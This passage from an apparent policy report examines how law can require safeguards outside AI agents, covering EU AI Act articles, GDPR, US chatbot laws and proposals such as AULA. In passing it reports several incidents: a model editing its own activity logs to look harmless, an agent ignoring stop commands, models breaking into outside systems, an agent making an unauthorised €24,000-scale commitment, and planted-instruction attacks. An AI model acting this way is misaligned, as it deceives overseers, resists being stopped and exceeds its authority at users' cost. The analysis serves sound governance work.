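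Brownsword would also require regulators to protect first the conditions for human life, for making choices and for moral development, then to respect the fundamental values of their own community, and only then to balance ordinary competing interests. *Law, technology, and society* (Brownsword, 2020) links such a ranking to a "triple licence" for technological measures. The ranking would rule out a system that did all its users' moral thinking for them. It helps less with most everyday limits on agents, which involve only ordinary interests, such as a customer's convenience and a bank's security.

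### Automatic compliance and legal protection

Hildebrandt, in *Legal Protection by Design*, distinguishes "legal by design" from "legal protection by design". The first means translating legal norms into code, or into the design of a computing system, so that compliance becomes wholly or partly automatic. The second means building the protections of fundamental rights and the rule of law into technology, including people's ability to contest a decision in court.

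She considers "legal by design" a contradiction in terms. Someone has to interpret legal norms to apply them, and that allows people to argue about them. In her view, a "law" that nobody can disobey is "discipline or administration". Hildebrandt (2017), in *Saved by Design?*, adds that the ambiguity of ordinary language lets people challenge received opinion, while computers need unambiguous instructions. She wants democratic law to set the defaults that technology imposes, and developers to make their systems' output testable and contestable.

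Suppose a bank's AI agent handles payments, and a customer named Leila asks it to send £300 to her brother abroad. The payment is lawful, but a fixed check blocks it because her brother has the same name as someone on a sanctions list. The agent tells Leila only that it cannot help. The check is an example of "legal by design", and it has worked as intended, because it stops every payment to a listed name. In a fraction of a second, the software has applied one reading of the ban, decided that her brother falls under it and enforced that decision. Hildebrandt objects to combining these tasks, which the law normally keeps separate.

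Leila can hardly contest the decision, because she may not realise that anyone made one. She might think that the agent misunderstood her or that the connection failed. Asking the agent may not help, because a model whose payment tool is missing can only guess why. FORGE and ActPlane explain their refusals to the agent but not to its user. Under "legal protection by design", the bank would also have to make a reason available to Leila, preferably directly from the software that refused, so that the model could not distort it.

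Hildebrandt holds that people can contest a system's output only if the system can be tested. An expert acting for Leila should be able to submit the same payment again and find out what triggered the refusal. This favours fixed checks, whose rules the expert can read and test, over guard models, whose written explanations may not describe what caused the verdict.

A technical block also changes who has to go to court. A driver who believes a parking ban is invalid can park anyway and make her argument if the city fines her. Leila would have to bring the case herself, pay for it and wait while her brother goes without the money. Few people would do that for £300, so a right to sue protects her only if the bank also offers a quick and cheap way to complain first.

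### Diver's five safeguards

*Digisprudence* (Diver, 2022) turns this kind of demand into requirements that designers should meet before they release software. The timing matters because a court cannot examine records that nobody designed the system to keep. Each requirement responds to a trait that makes software harder to challenge than written law.

| Safeguard | Trait it responds to | What it could mean for Leila |
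|---|---|---|
| Choice | Rules are rigid | She can supply her brother's date of birth to rule out a false match |
| Transparency | Rules are hidden | She learns which check refused the payment, who supplied it and why it exists |
| Delay | Rules take effect at once | The bank holds the payment for review instead of cancelling it |
| Oversight | Rules are hard to change after release | Someone keeps examining whether the matching rule is still justified |
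| Contestability | All of these together | A court can obtain and understand the evidence |

Diver thinks a long menu of settings can bewilder people, so more options are not always better. A designer should make a limit unchangeable only if a default or a suggestion would not be enough. Designers should also separate unrelated functions so that people can accept one and refuse another. A smart thermostat, for instance, may both heat a house and build a profile of its owner for profit. Similarly, Leila should be able to accept the bank's fraud checks without letting its agent study her spending for advertisers.

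Transparency covers where the code came from, what it is for and what it is doing. Purpose matters because an app can do things its users wouldn't expect, as when a torch app tracks their location. Diver wants people to be able to find out what they need when something goes wrong, and doesn't expect them to read every disclosure.

Delay can be useful, though it goes against most engineers' instincts. A phone that locks for longer after each wrong passcode inconveniences a forgetful owner but also hinders a thief. For AI agents, a pause helps only if somebody uses it to think, and Anthropic's paid testers mostly did not.

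Diver's strongest evidence concerns contestability and comes from the British Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, whose faults made it report false shortfalls in branch accounts. The courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced explicit evidence that it wasn't. But when Horizon reported a shortfall, it cut off the branch operators' access to the relevant logs, so they could not obtain that evidence. According to Diver, more than 1,000 operators lost their livelihoods, and over 900 were wrongly convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting. No court directly considered the faults until 2019.

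Horizon led to accusations rather than blocked actions, but Leila would face the same difficulty if the bank held the only record of its refusal. A detailed log, such as the one SARC produces, helps her only if the bank has to disclose it and the court does not assume it is correct.

The safeguards can also conflict with security. If the bank published exactly how it matches names, people on the sanctions list would learn how to avoid a match. Banks may have a legal duty not to warn customers whom they suspect of money laundering. Diver discusses a proposal to deposit a program's source code with a trusted third party, who would release it if a court ordered this, but objects that this helps only after something has gone wrong. The arrangement may still be the best available compromise for rules that have to stay secret, since a judge could test the bank's explanation without publishing the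 method.

Diver insists that illegitimate code should never be released, but accepts that perfect legitimacy is unlikely. Applying every safeguard in full would be excessive for an assistant that won't delete newsletters. The case for doing so is much stronger when an agent controls access to money, housing or work.

### Limits that no legislature debated

The bank's check at least enforces a public law. Companies set many other limits for their own reasons, without the procedures that legislatures have to follow. Brownsword recalls a US proposal from the 1970s for cars that would not move unless the occupants had fastened their seat belts. The Department of Transportation estimated that this would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year. Congress debated the proposal in 1974, and opponents won by arguing that liberty should sometimes come before safety in a private car. They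 may have been wrong, but they had to argue in public, and voters could remove them from office.

Lucy (2022), in *The Death of Law*, points out that carmakers could now stop cars from breaking the speed limit without consulting any public body. He thinks complaints about this are partly misplaced, because private organisations make ordinary rules too. Diver, who is more concerned, argues that because constitutions prevent legislatures from regulating people arbitrarily, firms with similar power over behaviour should also have to meet formal standards. How similar that power is depends largely on whether people can go elsewhere. Someone who dislikes one email assistant can choose another, but she can't easily leave the messaging service her employer uses.

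Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, applies the argument to platforms that block their users' AI agents. Amazon, for example, was blocking ChatGPT and other AI tools. Salesforce had changed its terms to stop companies such as Glean, an AI search company, from using data from Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service. Such restrictions limit an agent that works for the user, and the company imposing them may be the one the user wants to bargain with. Boulos hopes these agents will compare airfares for people or filter their social media feeds to suit their preferences, which a platform may have commercial reasons to prevent.

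Boulos describes this power as a form of private government and doubts that existing law can restrain it. Competition law targets abuses by monopolies, but blocking outside software is common across the industry. Anti-discrimination law doesn't help because the platforms shut everyone out alike. Boulos therefore proposes a legal right for people to access their data and the systems they depend on with whatever tools they choose. The ACCESS Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require large platforms to build interfaces that let outside agents examine and potentially remove a user's personal data.

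Boulos heads policy at Imbue, a company that makes tools for AI agents and would benefit from wider access. The platforms have good reasons for caution. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which prompted the first version of the ACCESS Act, a consulting firm gained unauthorised access to the data of millions of Facebook users and used it for political advertising. Agents add new dangers. A planted instruction can make a user's agent act against her interests, and a Slack workspace contains messages from colleagues who never agreed to let an outside company read them. Platforms also cannot manage agents they cannot identify, which makes Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity easier to understand.

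These reasons justify conditions on access more readily than a complete ban. A platform could require agents to identify themselves, give them narrow permissions such as view-only access, and withdraw access after misuse. If those measures would work, security does not justify excluding outside agents altogether, especially if the platform's own agent can read the same data. Boulos notes that the drafters of the ACCESS Act meant to leave platforms free to protect their users. But a platform that alone decides what protection requires could use that freedom to keep out a competitor. Someone independent would need the power to examine its security claim, just as a court should be able to examine the bank's refusal to pay Leila's brother.

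### Is code replacing law?

Modern law treats people as equals, holds them to general standards and accepts a limited range of excuses. Lucy expects this distinctive way of judging people to die out before 2061. If a car cannot speed, for example, no one needs to judge its driver for speeding.

Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, agree with Brownsword, Hildebrandt and Lucy that the law is changing in important ways but think the three exaggerate how new the change is. One of Brownsword's examples is a golf cart that uses satellite positioning to stay on a fixed path, which players previously faced a penalty for leaving. The players no longer have a rule to follow or break, but the people responsible for the cart's settings do, since they have to decide where it may go and answer for the result. In Ződi and Bódig's view, control by code still guides behaviour through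 norms, but it directs those norms at a few designers, owners and managers in order to constrain everyone else.

This describes AI agents well. When the agent refuses Leila's payment, the bank and its software supplier still have legal duties that a court can enforce.

Ződi and Bódig also think the critics compare code with the wrong kind of law. In criminal law, contract and negligence, people mostly decide for themselves how to comply, and courts settle disputes afterwards. But a large part of modern law prescribes conduct in detail, for example by requiring a particular type of fire alarm in buildings. These rules go back to the factory laws of the nineteenth century and multiplied from the 1960s. They leave little to individual judgement, and programmers can turn many of them into checklists and then into code. A hard constraint on an AI agent continues this trend.

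Ződi and Bódig still see a problem of balance between different ways of controlling behaviour, and they warn that nothing guarantees that public authorities will get that balance right. Public authorities are short of money and expertise, which makes automation attractive and leaves them dependent on the companies they regulate. Ződi and Bódig call part of the result "outsourced law". The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires platforms to handle complaints and give reasons for their decisions, but largely leaves them to decide how far freedom of expression extends under their own rules.

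Their answer works well against the prediction that law will die. But they deliberately set aside the risks to freedom and autonomy, so it is weaker against Brownsword's moral objection and Hildebrandt's demand for contestability. The bank's legal duties may remain unchanged while Leila is worse off than before, because those duties help her only after she discovers the refusal and proves that it was wrong.

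Their account also requires that some person or organisation remains responsible for what the software does. Lucy suggests that human responsibility may fade as systems increasingly act on patterns in data, a possibility that Ződi and Bódig dismiss as hypothetical for now. AI agents make this somewhat less hypothetical, since one agent can write the code that constrains another, as in the ActPlane experiments. But a company that used such code would still have chosen to rely on it. A court could hold the company responsible on that basis, much as the tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible when it tried to blame its chatbot.

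## Built-in safeguards that current law requires

Courts usually hold companies responsible for their software after the harm has happened. Legislatures can act earlier by requiring safeguards in the product itself, and several have begun to do this for AI.

Such laws differ in how much they leave to the company. For the email assistant, a law could require a result, such as never deleting a message the owner wanted to keep. It could require a capability, such as a way for the owner to stop the assistant at any moment. Or it could prescribe a particular mechanism, such as an access token that doesn't cover deletion. A company can try to achieve a result through training and instructions alone. A capability usually needs some software around the model, though the company chooses what to build. Only a prescribed mechanism determines where the limit is placed, and few current laws prescribe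 one.

### Logs and stop buttons

The EU's AI Act applies its most detailed technical requirements only to high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants but not ordinary email assistants.

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article requires only the capability and lets the provider decide how to produce them. Training a model to report its own actions cannot satisfy the requirement, because the model may leave something out. In AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Article 12 therefore calls for software outside the model, although logging alone doesn't stop the model from taking an action.

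For remote biometric identification, the article nearly prescribes a mechanism. The logs must at least show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The stadium's record of match 17 would therefore have to name Ana and Ben.

Article 14, in the European Commission's text, lets the provider ensure human oversight through measures "built, when technically feasible, into the high-risk AI system", measures it identifies for the deployer to carry out, or both. On this wording, a provider does not have to build in every technically possible safeguard and can leave some to the deployer if the oversight as a whole matches the risk.

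The people in charge must also be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The law again requires a capability and gives one mechanism as an example. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests that auditors check for a stop button, but its presence alone would reveal little about whether the system can be stopped. Summer Yue typed commands telling OpenClaw to stop, but the agent carried on. A switch that cuts off the agent's tool calls would be a "similar procedure", but a message that the model can ignore hardly qualifies.

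Bringing a system to a safe state can be harder than halting it. If someone stops a travel-booking program after it has cancelled a customer's old flight but before it has booked the new one, the customer has no ticket. The provider would need to work out in advance which steps belong together and what the software should do if someone interrupts them.

### Security and marked content

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It lists threats, such as attackers tampering with training data, and calls for technical solutions that suit the risk. It requires a result without prescribing a particular mechanism.

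Article 50(2) covers far more products, because it is not limited to high-risk systems. The law firm summary *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, by Paul Weiss, explains that providers of systems generating synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect where it came from. The technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". Tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input are exempt.

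This requirement, too, mainly specifies a result, though it narrows the means, since a visible caption alone would not be machine-readable. The provider can still choose, for example, to attach information to the file or hide a watermark in the image. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed a code of practice as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The code is voluntary, so a company can use other methods if it can show that they work.

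China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require providers to record in a file's metadata (the descriptive information stored with it) that the content is AI-generated, along with the provider's name or code and a reference number. Many kinds of content also need a label that people can see or hear. A user can ask for a copy without this label, but the provider must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record of the request for at least six months. Platforms that distribute content must check the metadata and add their own warnings.

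An inspector can check a Chinese provider's file in seconds by reading its metadata. But a screenshot of the image contains none of that metadata, even though the provider complied with the rule. A mark that disappears so easily might not count as "robust" in the EU, but to establish that, a regulator would have to test the mark and decide how much tampering it should survive.

### New dates and two new bans

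The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply them were late. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 15 and 50(2). It also amended Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices, to ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent or that produce child sexual abuse material.

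Under both bans, legality can depend on whether the system has safeguards. A company may not sell a system intended for producing such material. If the system has another purpose, selling it is illegal only if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system also lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that comes to light.

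Suppose a company sells a general photo editor that will undress anyone in a picture on request. The company breaks the law by selling the editor without safeguards, even if it never advertised this use. A school that uses the same editor to brighten class photographs does nothing wrong, because the ban on use applies only to people who use a system for the prohibited purpose. The duty to build safeguards falls on the provider, who is best placed to build them.

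The bans do not specify which safeguards to use. The Regulation's preamble mentions training the model to refuse, careful prompt design, filters, usage restrictions and systems for detecting abuse. It calls such measures adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article itself sets a stricter test, requiring measures to "reliably prevent" the material, so providers and regulators may disagree about how many failures are acceptable.

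| Provision of the AI Act | Key words | What the law fixes | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5, new bans | "reliably prevent" | A result | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 12, logging | "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" | A capability, plus minimum log contents for remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14, oversight | "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" | A capability | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
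| Article 15, security | "an appropriate level" | A result | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 50(2), marking | "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" | A result, in machine-readable form | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |

Where the table gives two dates for a high-risk requirement, the earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

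High-risk systems on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recruitment agent that first went on sale in November 2027 could lawfully run without Article 12 logs for some time. The exemption may not last long, because developers often replace the model inside an agent, and that might well count as a significant change.

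### Data protection by default

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers any company whose assistant handles customers' personal data, whether or not the assistant is high-risk. Article 25 requires the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures", which can include rules for staff as well as software.

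The article is stricter about defaults. Unless someone changes the settings, the controller may process "only personal data which are necessary for each specific purpose". This rule sets a required result, and view-only access can fall short of it. Google's viewing permission prevents deletion but gives access to the whole mailbox, and an assistant that summarises yesterday's email does not need ten years of messages. Telling the model to ignore the older messages would not solve the problem, because the software has already processed them by passing them to the model. The company would have to set a limit outside the model, so that the software fetches only yesterday's messages.

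Spain's data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance on AI agents in February 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that the guidance calls for an agent's memory to be kept separate for each user and each processing activity, with strict limits on how long data stays there. It also adopts a "rule of 2" from security engineering, under which an agent without human oversight should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take autonomous action that affects people.

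The attack in FORGE's main example needed all three abilities, so withholding any one of them would have prevented it. Instructing the AI to be careful removes none of them, so complying with the rule in effect means withholding a permission or having a person check. But the rule is one national authority's rule of thumb for applying the GDPR, and it doesn't settle what the AI Act requires.

### Is "do not delete files" a security control?

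Nannini and colleagues argue that the AI Act itself requires access limits outside the model. In their view, an instruction such as "do not delete files" in a system prompt "is not a security control", because the model may disregard it.

They start from the duty in Article 15 to make high-risk systems resilient against outsiders who try to change what the systems do. A planted instruction is one such attempt, and a system prompt cannot reliably stop it, so they conclude that the protection has to sit where the model's output cannot alter it. Their example is an email summariser with read-only access.

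They derive further requirements from the same duty. An agent should never be able to do more than the user it works for can. Its permissions should shrink when it handles untrusted material, and its logs should distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. They apply the same reasoning to human oversight under Article 14. Training may have rewarded a model for evading its monitors, so oversight also needs constraints outside the model.

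The paper cites Article 15(4) for resilience against unauthorised third parties, but in the official text that duty is in Article 15(5). Paragraph 4 concerns "errors, faults or inconsistencies". If an agent deletes files because a stranger's message tricked it, paragraph 5 applies, but if it lost track of an instruction, as Yue believed hers did, the provider has to meet paragraph 4 instead. That paragraph requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" and mentions backups as one way to achieve this, so a provider could argue that being able to restore the files is enough. The case for a limit outside the model is therefore stronger against attackers than against an agent's own mistakes.

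Neither paragraph mentions access rights or where a limit must be implemented. The email summariser in the paper's example would rarely be a high-risk system, so Article 15 would not usually apply to it. Article 15 would apply to a recruitment agent that could delete candidates' applications.

### Authority for and against this reading

European standards bodies are writing detailed technical standards for the Act, and a company that follows a finished and officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. A standard that required access limits outside the model would therefore have great influence. But most of the drafts were confidential when Nannini and colleagues' paper appeared in April 2026, and they acknowledge that they deduced what the standards will require from the Act itself.

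The European Commission has not settled the question either. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the existing rules cover agents, but calls the Commission's thinking "only preliminary" and does not discuss where access limits belong. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk, and leave the requirements to later guidance. They also state that such guidelines are not binding, and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The high-risk requirements do not yet apply, so no provider has had to defend in court the use of a prompt as its only access control.

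The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027, requires software products to prevent unauthorised access through "appropriate control mechanisms", such as systems that manage identities and permissions. The omnibus confirms that a high-risk AI system meeting the relevant conditions of that Act also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This is the nearest EU product law comes to explicitly requiring access control. But the requirement concerns who can get into a product and barely addresses what an agent may do once it is running. Nannini and colleagues point out that the general standards under the Act cover conventional security but not planted instructions. A provider might therefore formally satisfy Article 15 without having dealt with the main threat to its agent.

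The omnibus also counts against this reading, because its list of safeguards for the new bans includes refusal training and prompt design. EU legislators evidently see some value in measures inside the model. The comparison is limited, though, because a permission setting can easily block deletion but can't distinguish a lawful portrait from an unlawful one.

The claim that Article 15 always requires limits outside the model therefore goes further than the text. It is much more convincing where the possible harm is serious and an outside limit is easy to add. Security measures have to suit the risk, and in Shang and colleagues' test, about one in seven violating episodes still succeeded when the agent had the policy only in its prompt. A provider would find it hard to defend that failure rate if it could easily have removed the permission.

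Nannini and colleagues' boldest conclusion is that a provider cannot meet the high-risk requirements if it cannot trace how an agent's behaviour changes after release, for instance because its memory grows or it finds new ways to combine tools. They argue that such a provider cannot show that the agent is still the system it assessed. They recommend regularly saving a record of the agent's tools, memory and policies to compare with the original. When they wrote, the requirements were due in August 2026, and the postponement gives providers at least another sixteen months to build such records.

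### Standards and chatbot laws in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to these articles. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose technical standards are generally voluntary, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. A month earlier, it had asked the public for information on threats such as planted instructions and tampered data, and on how to manage agents' identities so that a service can tell which agent is acting and with whose permission. Nannini and colleagues take this as a sign that US and EU thinking is converging. A voluntary standard is not legally binding by itself, but customers can write it into contracts, and courts may consult it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

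Some states have gone further for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. New York's law, in force since November 2025, makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion unless it "contains a protocol" for detecting signs that a user may be suicidal and referring that user to crisis services. The product itself has to be able to detect these signs and respond, so a written policy alone would not be enough. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires the operator to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. That wording is closer to requiring a policy, though the chatbot may not talk to users unless the protocol is in place.

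Both laws also require a simple timed reminder. In New York, the companion must remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California requires a similar reminder, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the operator knows are minors. A timer in the surrounding software can trigger the reminder whatever the model outputs, and an inspector can check compliance by timing the reminders.

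Legislators could define the reminder exactly, but detecting a suicidal user matters far more and requires judgement that a timer cannot supply. Neither law specifies whether that judgement should come from the chatbot's own training or from a separate model that checks the conversation. California's law likewise requires only "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images.

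### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Act also places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm, and must adequately protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks. The Act requires these results but does not prescribe a sandbox, a network boundary or a test environment without internet access. Those safeguards failed or were missing when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems.

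The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The requests concern OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said they cover "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

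Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Some rely on its research exemption, which covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and these models were being tested. However, the Act's preamble calls for cybersecurity protection "along the entire model lifecycle", which suggests that some duties begin before release. The exemption also fits a model that has never been released better than one already on sale that its developer is testing again.

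*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was studying the companies' answers and could open formal investigations that month. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that the decision might slip into January. A company in breach faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the cases go ahead, the Commission will have to decide whether a general duty to mitigate risk requires a developer to contain its models physically and technically, or whether telling them, wrongly, that they had no internet access was enough.

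## Choosing which obligations must be technically enforced

If the Commission finds that the AI Act required OpenAI and Anthropic to contain their models technically, the companies will learn of that requirement only after the break-ins. A legislature can give clearer notice by deciding in advance which obligations need a safeguard outside the model and which can rely on training, instructions or the threat of a lawsuit.

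Three proposals make this choice differently. O'Keefe and colleagues would test agents before they enter service to see whether they reliably obey the law. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, would have software block any act that an agent has no recorded authority to perform. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would have courts step in after something has gone wrong and judge developers by the safeguards they had built.

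### Tests before use and penalties afterwards

O'Keefe and colleagues begin by noting that a legislature could impose duties on anyone who develops, possesses or uses an agent, or deploys one for others. The duties could vary in strictness. A developer might have to take reasonable care that its agent follows the law, while a deployer might be strictly liable if the agent breaks the law, meaning liable without proof of carelessness.

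The legislature could enforce these duties before or after an agent causes harm. Road law does both, since drivers need a licence before they drive and pay damages if they injure someone. For AI agents, a court could treat using an agent that is not law-following as negligence in itself, or award punitive damages against a reckless developer. Congress could also let people sue the federal government over harm its agents cause, despite the immunities that usually protect it.

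O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that such penalties are enough where the stakes are high. Unlawful conduct by a capable agent may be hard to detect, victims may be unable to prove what caused their loss, and some companies will be unable to pay. They therefore propose requiring agents to reach a minimum score in an official evaluation before deployment, at least in government. They are undecided about private agents, because a licensing system like the one for medicines could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty. A lighter rule would require developers to publish which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so.

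A minimum score would exclude agents that break the law even under observation, but not those that behave better when they recognise a test. A ministry might also conclude from an official score that it no longer needs to restrict the agent's access.

Some of the article's other ideas work outside the agent. For example, if an agent that isn't law-following misleads someone into a bad contract, the law could let that person cancel it. This wouldn't stop the agent from obtaining the signature, but the signature would no longer bind the victim. The remedy works well when the victim has only made a promise, but badly when their money has already left the country.

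An agent would need a way to decide what the law requires when that is uncertain. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict how a court would rule, but acknowledge that many rules that bind governments never reach a court. In making the prediction, the agent would also have to disregard some ways of influencing the ruling, such as bribing the judge. No fixed check could settle such questions, so a general duty to obey the law has to depend largely on the agent's judgement.

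### Blocking acts without recorded authority

Blycha and colleagues address narrower questions that software can answer more exactly: who is legally responsible for an AI agent, and what that person authorised. Their proposed design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), would record both. Existing technical protocols can establish that an agent has access to a service, but not these two facts.

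The responsible person registers the agent, then signs documents that set out its powers, partly in ordinary legal language and partly in code. A component outside the model, the "legal interlock", checks each legally significant act against these documents before the act takes effect. It can allow the act, refuse it or refer it to a person.

In one of their examples, a corporate client tells Bank A's payments agent to send money to Bank B. The interlock checks the payment against the agent's limit, the client's instruction and the terms the parties have agreed. If the amount exceeds the limit, the interlock requests a decision from a central record system before releasing the money. Bank B's agent has its own interlock, which applies the same terms. If the client withdraws the instruction, the record system notifies Bank A's interlock and the agent loses its authority to pay. An agent can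 also create helpers, but it can never give them more authority than it has.

An authorised action can still be unlawful. A fraudster could register an agent and authorise it to send false invoices, each within the agent's limits. AULA lets the signed documents refer to legislation, but a person or system still has to judge whether an invoice is deceptive, and that judgement can be wrong. The interlock checks amounts, recipients and expiry dates exactly. For other duties, its main benefit is to give victims a better chance of finding a person to sue.

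There is no evidence yet of how well AULA works. Blycha and colleagues describe its protections as design claims that still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks. They are running a simulation but have no results, and have not published how much delay the checks add. They also warn that badly drafted documents could do more harm than they prevent. The proposal is developed enough to justify a trial in banking, where firms already keep detailed records of authority, but not a mandate for every agent.

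### Judging developers by their safeguards

Yao discusses an agent that probably needed such a limit. The *New York Times* reported in March 2026 that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend.

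Yao compares this with hiring an independent contractor. A client who sets the goal and leaves the methods to the contractor is generally not liable if those methods cause harm. Heyneman set a goal, and the agent chose sponsorship as the means. If the agent's makers let it negotiate and commit money without a spending cap or a confirmation step, they may be responsible for the result. A user who knowingly gave it unlimited authority to make contracts would share the blame.

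Yao derives a "Reasonable Agent" standard from such cases. The developer should make the agent ask for confirmation before any act that is irreversible, affects other people, involves significant money or has legal consequences. The agent should show its sources and uncertainty, and check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal. Whoever controls the records should keep logs that reveal tampering. If the logs are missing, a court could infer that their contents were unfavourable to that party, or make it prove it was not at fault. This would give companies less reason to keep poor records.

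Users could waive some of this protection by choosing an autonomous mode, provided they understood what they were accepting. But letting an agent "send replies autonomously" does not authorise it to invent damaging claims about someone else. This limit on waivers is sensible because the person defamed never agreed to the risk.

Yao argues that judges could apply the standard without expertise in machine learning, because they would only need to check whether specific features were present. That check works for a spending cap, but a confirmation button can be present and still achieve little, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed. Yao accepts that users may get used to such prompts. Nobody has yet tested the standard against real court decisions.

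Unlike a mandate, a lawsuit can help even if nobody foresaw the accident. California has made such suits easier by barring the defence that the AI acted autonomously. But a lawsuit helps only after the harm, and only if the victim can find a defendant able to pay.

### Five criteria for a mandate

A legislature can combine these approaches, but it needs a way to decide which one suits each duty. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), a paper on turning international and US standards into controls for AI agents, comes closest to providing one. It assigns each requirement to one of four places: the system's design, automatic checks while it runs, referral to a person, or evidence for auditors. Automatic checks are most useful when software can observe the event, the rule is precise and intervention must come before the harm occurs. For other requirements, the paper recommends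 relying on system design, human review and evidence for auditors.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) similarly says that a checker can enforce the outer limits of an agent's behaviour, such as which types of action need prior authorisation, but not a mission goal written in ordinary language, which is too vague.

Together with the evidence on rigid limits, these sources suggest five criteria:

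1. **Definition:** can the law say in advance what counts as a breach?
2. **Visibility:** can software obtain the necessary facts before the act?
3. **Harm:** how serious would a breach be, and could anyone reverse it?
4. **Exceptions:** how often would the forbidden act be lawful and wanted?
5. **Verification:** can an authority confirm that the safeguard works?

The criteria of definition and visibility come from the two papers. The papers, Yao's list of high-risk acts, and Besanson's rule that the time allowed for human review should depend on how long an action stays reversible all help explain why harm matters. The criterion of exceptions is an inference from cases such as Fresno's water fines and DJI's locked drones. The criterion of verification extends Yao's argument about courts to regulators. The set of five is a synthesis of these sources, and nobody has tested it as a method for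 drafting laws.

A fixed check cannot directly enforce a duty that fails the test of definition or visibility. If the duty passes both tests, the legislature has to compare the harm a check would prevent with the lawful activity it would disrupt. Whether a legal mandate would achieve more than a company's own promise then depends on whether the check can be verified.

Suppose a bank's agents attempt 10,000 large payments a year, of which 50 are mistakes that lose £20,000 each. Holding every large payment until a customer confirms it would save £1 million if customers caught all the mistakes. It would also delay 9,950 payments that customers wanted. If each delay costs £30, the delays cost £298,500 in total, and the hold is worthwhile. But if the bank can usually recover mistaken payments, so that the average loss is £2,000, the saving falls to £100,000 and the hold costs more than it saves.

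Averages are less helpful when one failure could be catastrophic, or when the people at risk have no say. Ghoroghi proposes a test for such cases, adapted from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. A rule should be hard to change if the worst harm from letting the people present change it exceeds the worst harm from keeping it rigid. The harm from changing it usually falls on absent or future people. Ghoroghi is writing about buildings, but the test also helps to decide who may switch off a limit on an agent. Users should be able to raise a cap that protects only their own money, but the stadium's staff should not be able to switch off the two-person check, because it protects visitors whom a camera may have misidentified.

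### Eight duties compared

The table applies the five criteria to duties that a legislature might consider. The answers are judgements, and they could change with the setting.

| Duty | Definition | Visibility | Harm | Exceptions | Verification | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
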